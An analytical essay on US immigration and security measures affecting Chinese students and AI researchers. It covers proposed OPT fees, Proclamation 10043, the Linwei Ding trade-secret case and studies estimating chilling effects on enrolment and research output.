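The latest proposal would charge universities when their students take part in Optional Practical Training (OPT), the work period after a degree. A university would pay $70,000 when a student first takes part and $30,000 for any later period, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). DHS says the fees would combat fraud, including "pay-to-stay" schemes, and make universities more careful about whom they recommend, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). The public comment period closed on 9 November, and NoticeWatch's *Optional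 Practical Training Fees* (2026) lists no effective date.

| Measure | Who it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China Initiative | Researchers with suspected or undisclosed ties to China | Ended in 2022 |
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers from certain institutions | In force |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Employers recruiting mainly from abroad | Two federal judges have ruled against it |
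| $103,265 H-1B fee | Companies applying under the annual cap | Proposed |
| Four-year limit on stays | Foreign students of all nationalities | A nationwide court order blocks it while the case continues |
| OPT fees | Universities with foreign graduates who want to work | Proposed |

The fees would affect the leading AI companies much less than other employers. A science graduate who used all three years of OPT would cost the university $100,000. If about 300 Chinese citizens a year earn American doctorates in AI, one year's class would cost $30 million. Companies that offer researchers very large pay packages could easily cover that if the rules let them reimburse universities. A startup could struggle to reimburse the fee for a junior engineer with a master's degree, and a university would have little reason to pay it for a graduate who was leaving anyway.

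### Chinese limits on travel

Beijing restricts travel less openly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's owner was holding their passports.

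Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell how many researchers the guidance covers, how strictly officials enforce it or how many trips it has prevented. A Chinese researcher who stays away from an American conference could be following official advice, worrying about a visa refusal or avoiding a long flight. The reports are good evidence that officials discourage some travel, but they don't support an estimate of the guidance's effect.

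In March 2020 the Chinese government also stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, according to Flynn and colleagues. They consider such Chinese policies gradual and mostly not aimed at the United States, so they attribute the sudden changes in their data mainly to US actions.

### The security case and Linwei Ding

Supporters of restrictions can point to actual thefts. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he stole information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Trial evidence showed that he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved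 in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors emphasised Ding's application to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, and presentations in which he told investors about Beijing's support for AI.

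In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found the evidence on this point insufficient, but he upheld Ding's theft convictions. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in startups. Americans can no longer buy significant stakes in any of the five.

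Ding's conviction is strong evidence that AI companies hold unpublished knowledge worth stealing and that one employee can copy a great deal of it. It is weaker support for restricting students, because Ding was already at Google when Proclamation 10043 took effect. Higher visa fees don't help identify thieves either. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, two years after the China Initiative ended, so they didn't need the initiative to pursue him. Tighter limits on who can copy sensitive files would address the problem more directly, whatever the employee's nationality.

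Proclamation 10043 is meant to stop people from learning legally at American universities and later using their skills for the Chinese military. Courts can't prevent this, because nobody has stolen anything. Judging whether the proclamation helps requires knowing what the excluded students did instead. DeepSeek's core staff include people with undergraduate degrees from Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology, so researchers from those universities can do leading AI work without American training.

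Restrictions may also have changed behaviour in the way their supporters wanted. The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that technical collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019 and that the fall coincided with the China Initiative, and it concludes that policies to protect research are having an effect. But the pandemic began at almost the same time, and a drop in joint papers doesn't show that China gained less military or commercial knowledge. The Strategist also reports that Chinese researchers have strengthened their ties with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

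### The argument that restrictions cost more than they protect

Simon and Wagner (2025) argue in a Quincy Institute paper that treating scientific exchange as a security threat has come to overshadow its benefits. Critics of the restrictions point out that most Chinese science graduates stay in the United States after a doctorate, so the country gains their later work as well as their tuition or labour as students. They argue that a measure aimed at a few thieves can frighten a far larger group who have done nothing wrong. Those with the best offers elsewhere can leave most easily, and some will join Chinese competitors.

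This argument has some force. The China Initiative produced 77 cases, while Flynn and colleagues' sample of researchers based in the United States contains 45,177 people they classify as ethnically Chinese. Even a small loss of output per person would add up to many papers.

But the count of cases doesn't measure what the initiative prevented. Someone who decided against copying a file because of the prosecutions would leave no trace in the data. There is also no good way to compare lost papers with a leaked secret. A leaked method for training a leading AI model could be worth more than thousands of ordinary papers, or it could matter little because competitors would have worked it out within months. *Science Without Borders?*, a review of research on scientific exchange by Ganguli and MacGarvie (2026), finds substantial and lasting costs from disrupting that exchange. It finds much less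 evidence on how openness or restriction affects national security, so the dispute is hard to settle.

### What changed after 2016

Flynn and colleagues give the broadest estimate of the harm. They treat 2016 as the start of the downturn in relations, because Donald Trump made hostility to China a theme of that year's presidential campaign. Their data end in 2019, so they exclude the effects of the pandemic and Proclamation 10043.

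The study used CVs from the ORCID registry for data on students and graduates. It estimated from names who was ethnically Chinese, then used difference-in-differences to compare changes in that group with changes among everyone else. Data on papers and citations came from Dimensions, a large publications database.

| Outcome | Comparison | Change after 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students starting a doctorate in the US | Other doctoral students | −3.5 points, or about 15% |
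| Ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities taking a first job there | Other graduates | −3.6 points, or about 4% |
| Share of references in China-based papers that go to American work | References to British work | −1.4 points, or about 6.5% |
| Share of references in American papers that go to Chinese work | British papers | No measurable change |
| Papers a year by ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Similar researchers of other backgrounds | About −8% |
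| Papers a year by China-based researchers who had relied on American work | Those who had relied on British work | About −2%, indistinguishable from zero |

The enrolment estimate comes from 129,223 people who started doctorates worldwide between 2008 and 2019. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 2 to 5 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 15%. Among ethnically Chinese students from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 points. These are the students American departments most want, and they presumably have the most alternatives.

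Flynn and colleagues calculate that 5,760 Chinese citizens stayed away from American doctoral programmes over four years, which may be too high. They put the number enrolled in 2015 at 34,510 and assume that doctorates last five years, which implies about 6,900 new students a year. Losing 15% of those each year for four years comes to about 4,100. Both figures cover all of science and engineering. People who post complete CVs on ORCID also publish more than average.

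The citation result could reflect a general trend for Chinese scientists to rely more on Chinese research. Comparing American with British work is meant to remove that trend, but American papers received about 21% of the references in China-based papers and British ones about 4%. If Chinese authors had cut both by 8%, the American share would have fallen by 1.7 points and the British share by 0.3, and the difference of 1.4 points is the same as the estimated effect. However, the change was abrupt in 2016, whereas Chinese science had been improving for years, and the fall was larger for recent, highly cited American papers. Both facts support Flynn and colleagues' reading.

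Researchers already in the United States seem to have suffered more than those in China. Ethnically Chinese researchers wrote fewer papers and were 10% more likely to stop publishing altogether. The 10% figure doesn't account for any earlier gap between them and the researchers they were compared with, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in papers.

Another reason for caution in applying the productivity result to AI is that companies were hiring machine-learning researchers rapidly in these years, and people who move to a company often publish less. Flynn and colleagues don't list research field among the traits used to match the two groups. If ethnically Chinese scientists were more likely to work in computing, some of their apparent fall in output could come from taking jobs at companies such as Google.

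Flynn and colleagues convert the 8% into about 92,000 missing papers. They acknowledge that the true number may be lower because they count a paper once for each affected author.

### Fear, formal rules or opportunities in China

The fall in enrolment began two years before the China Initiative, the trade war and the first new visa limits for Chinese students in sensitive subjects. Other research found no jump in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants in 2016. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to a chilling effect, in which people stayed away or withdrew because they expected hostility, even where no rule stopped them.

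Local politics also seems to have mattered. Enrolment of ethnically Chinese students fell by 3.5 points at universities in Republican-leaning states and did not fall measurably in Democratic-leaning ones. Flynn and colleagues also obtained application figures from one university in each group of states. Applications from Chinese citizens fell by about a third relative to those from other applicants at the university in the Republican-leaning state, with no such fall at the other. Students apply before they request a visa, so visa refusals can't explain the difference, though two universities are too few to represent the country.

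Better opportunities in China are the main rival explanation. Chinese universities were improving and Beijing was spending heavily on research, so students might have stayed at home whatever happened in Washington. Three findings count against this as the main cause:

- Ethnically Chinese students did not become more likely to enrol in Chinese universities after 2016. Other English-speaking countries gained 2.2 points, which is about three-fifths of what the United States lost.
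- American enrolment also fell among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China, by 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 points among those who had. Improvements at Chinese universities should matter much less to the first group.
- Indian graduates of American universities remained as likely as before to stay, or became more so. A general decline in the American job market would have affected them too.

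The 1.6-point gap between students with and without Chinese schooling roughly indicates how much depended on conditions specific to China. It could reflect better opportunities there or fear of American suspicion, but it could also be due to chance, because the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

These tests don't rule out growing opportunities at Chinese companies as a cause of the decline, and those opportunities probably mattered more in AI than in most sciences. A student who skipped a doctorate to join a Beijing startup would not appear in the enrolment data. The tests also stop in 2019. China's universities and AI companies have improved greatly since then, so opportunities at home may explain much more of the decline in later years.

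Surveys suggest that fear was widespread among scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. In one that Yu Xie and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2023, 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% feared conducting research and 61% had considered leaving the country. In another survey, from 2021, 50.7% of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of other scientists.

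Worried people may be more willing to answer such questions. The 2021 survey's comparison with other scientists is stronger evidence, because it shows that Chinese scientists were more afraid than colleagues under the same government and in the same universities.

### Studies of the investigations

Federal investigations of scientists began in earnest in 2018 with the China Initiative. Aghion and colleagues used the Scopus publications database to follow researchers in China who had American co-authors before the initiative. After it began, the average quality of these researchers' papers and co-authors declined. The decline was larger for more productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

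Flynn and colleagues found almost no loss among China-based researchers, but they studied a different group from Aghion and colleagues. Researchers who only read and cite American papers can keep doing so when relations worsen, while those who depend on an American collaborator may lose their projects. Aghion and colleagues' result supports the idea that researchers gain something from personal contact that they don't get from published papers. It could also mean that strong American partners had helped raise these researchers' citation counts, and that the work itself changed less than the counts did.

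In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began a parallel campaign, investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, compared American scientists who had collaborated with people in China to those who had collaborated with people in other countries. After 2018 the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive than the others, especially when the study took the impact of their papers into account.

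Comparing two groups who both worked with foreigners removes some of the pandemic's effect, since Covid disrupted travel everywhere. Some may remain, because the study runs to 2021 and China kept its borders closed longer than most countries.

None of these studies shows what happened in AI. The NIH study covers medical and life sciences, and Aghion and colleagues cover Chinese research in general. Flynn and colleagues include computing among their 11 fields but give no separate estimate for it, and the PNAS survey covers scientists of many kinds. Medical researchers also differ from AI researchers at Google in that they depend on NIH grants, which gives investigators great power over them.

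AI may have escaped some of the damage. California and Massachusetts, which have several of the best AI departments, are among the Democratic-leaning states where enrolment held up. AI researchers can also earn far more in the United States than most scientists. Most of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed despite the restrictions.

Officials treat AI as one of the most sensitive technologies, and AI researchers often come from the top Chinese universities whose students turned away from the United States most. The losses may therefore be mainly students who never came, whom a study of people already in the country can't detect.

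### The measures since 2025

No causal study yet covers the measures introduced since 2025, and a good one will be harder to do. Student-visa arrivals in August 2026 were 28% lower than in August 2024, according to 虎嗅网. Arrivals from India fell by about 50,000 and those from China by about 23,000. Proclamation 10043 doesn't apply to Indians, so a large part of the total fall must come from the newer general measures or something else that affects all foreign students.

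Among universities that reported fewer new international students in autumn 2026, nearly nine in ten cited the visa process and seven in ten cited travel restrictions. In the same survey, 95% of universities said foreign students would probably consider other countries if Optional Practical Training (OPT) ended, 凤凰网 reports. Universities oppose the fee and would have to pay it, so their prediction isn't neutral. The proposed rule isn't in force, but it may already deter students who are deciding where to apply.

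Federal research funding fell at the same time. New doctoral enrolment dropped by 11% in autumn 2025 at 42 leading universities, whose association blamed cancelled and delayed grants. For autumn 2026, doctoral applications from abroad fell by 21% in a similar survey of 55 universities. The drop in applications can't simply reflect departments offering fewer places, because it happened before admission. But prospective applicants read about the cuts, and some may not have applied because they doubted that a department could support them for five or six years.

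Researchers could separate these causes by comparing applications to the same departments. Grant cuts affect American and foreign applicants alike, while visa rules affect only foreigners, so a larger fall in foreign applications would suggest that the rules had an effect. Comparing Chinese applicants with other foreigners would help isolate the effect of measures aimed at China, if the comparison also accounted for the growing appeal of staying in China.
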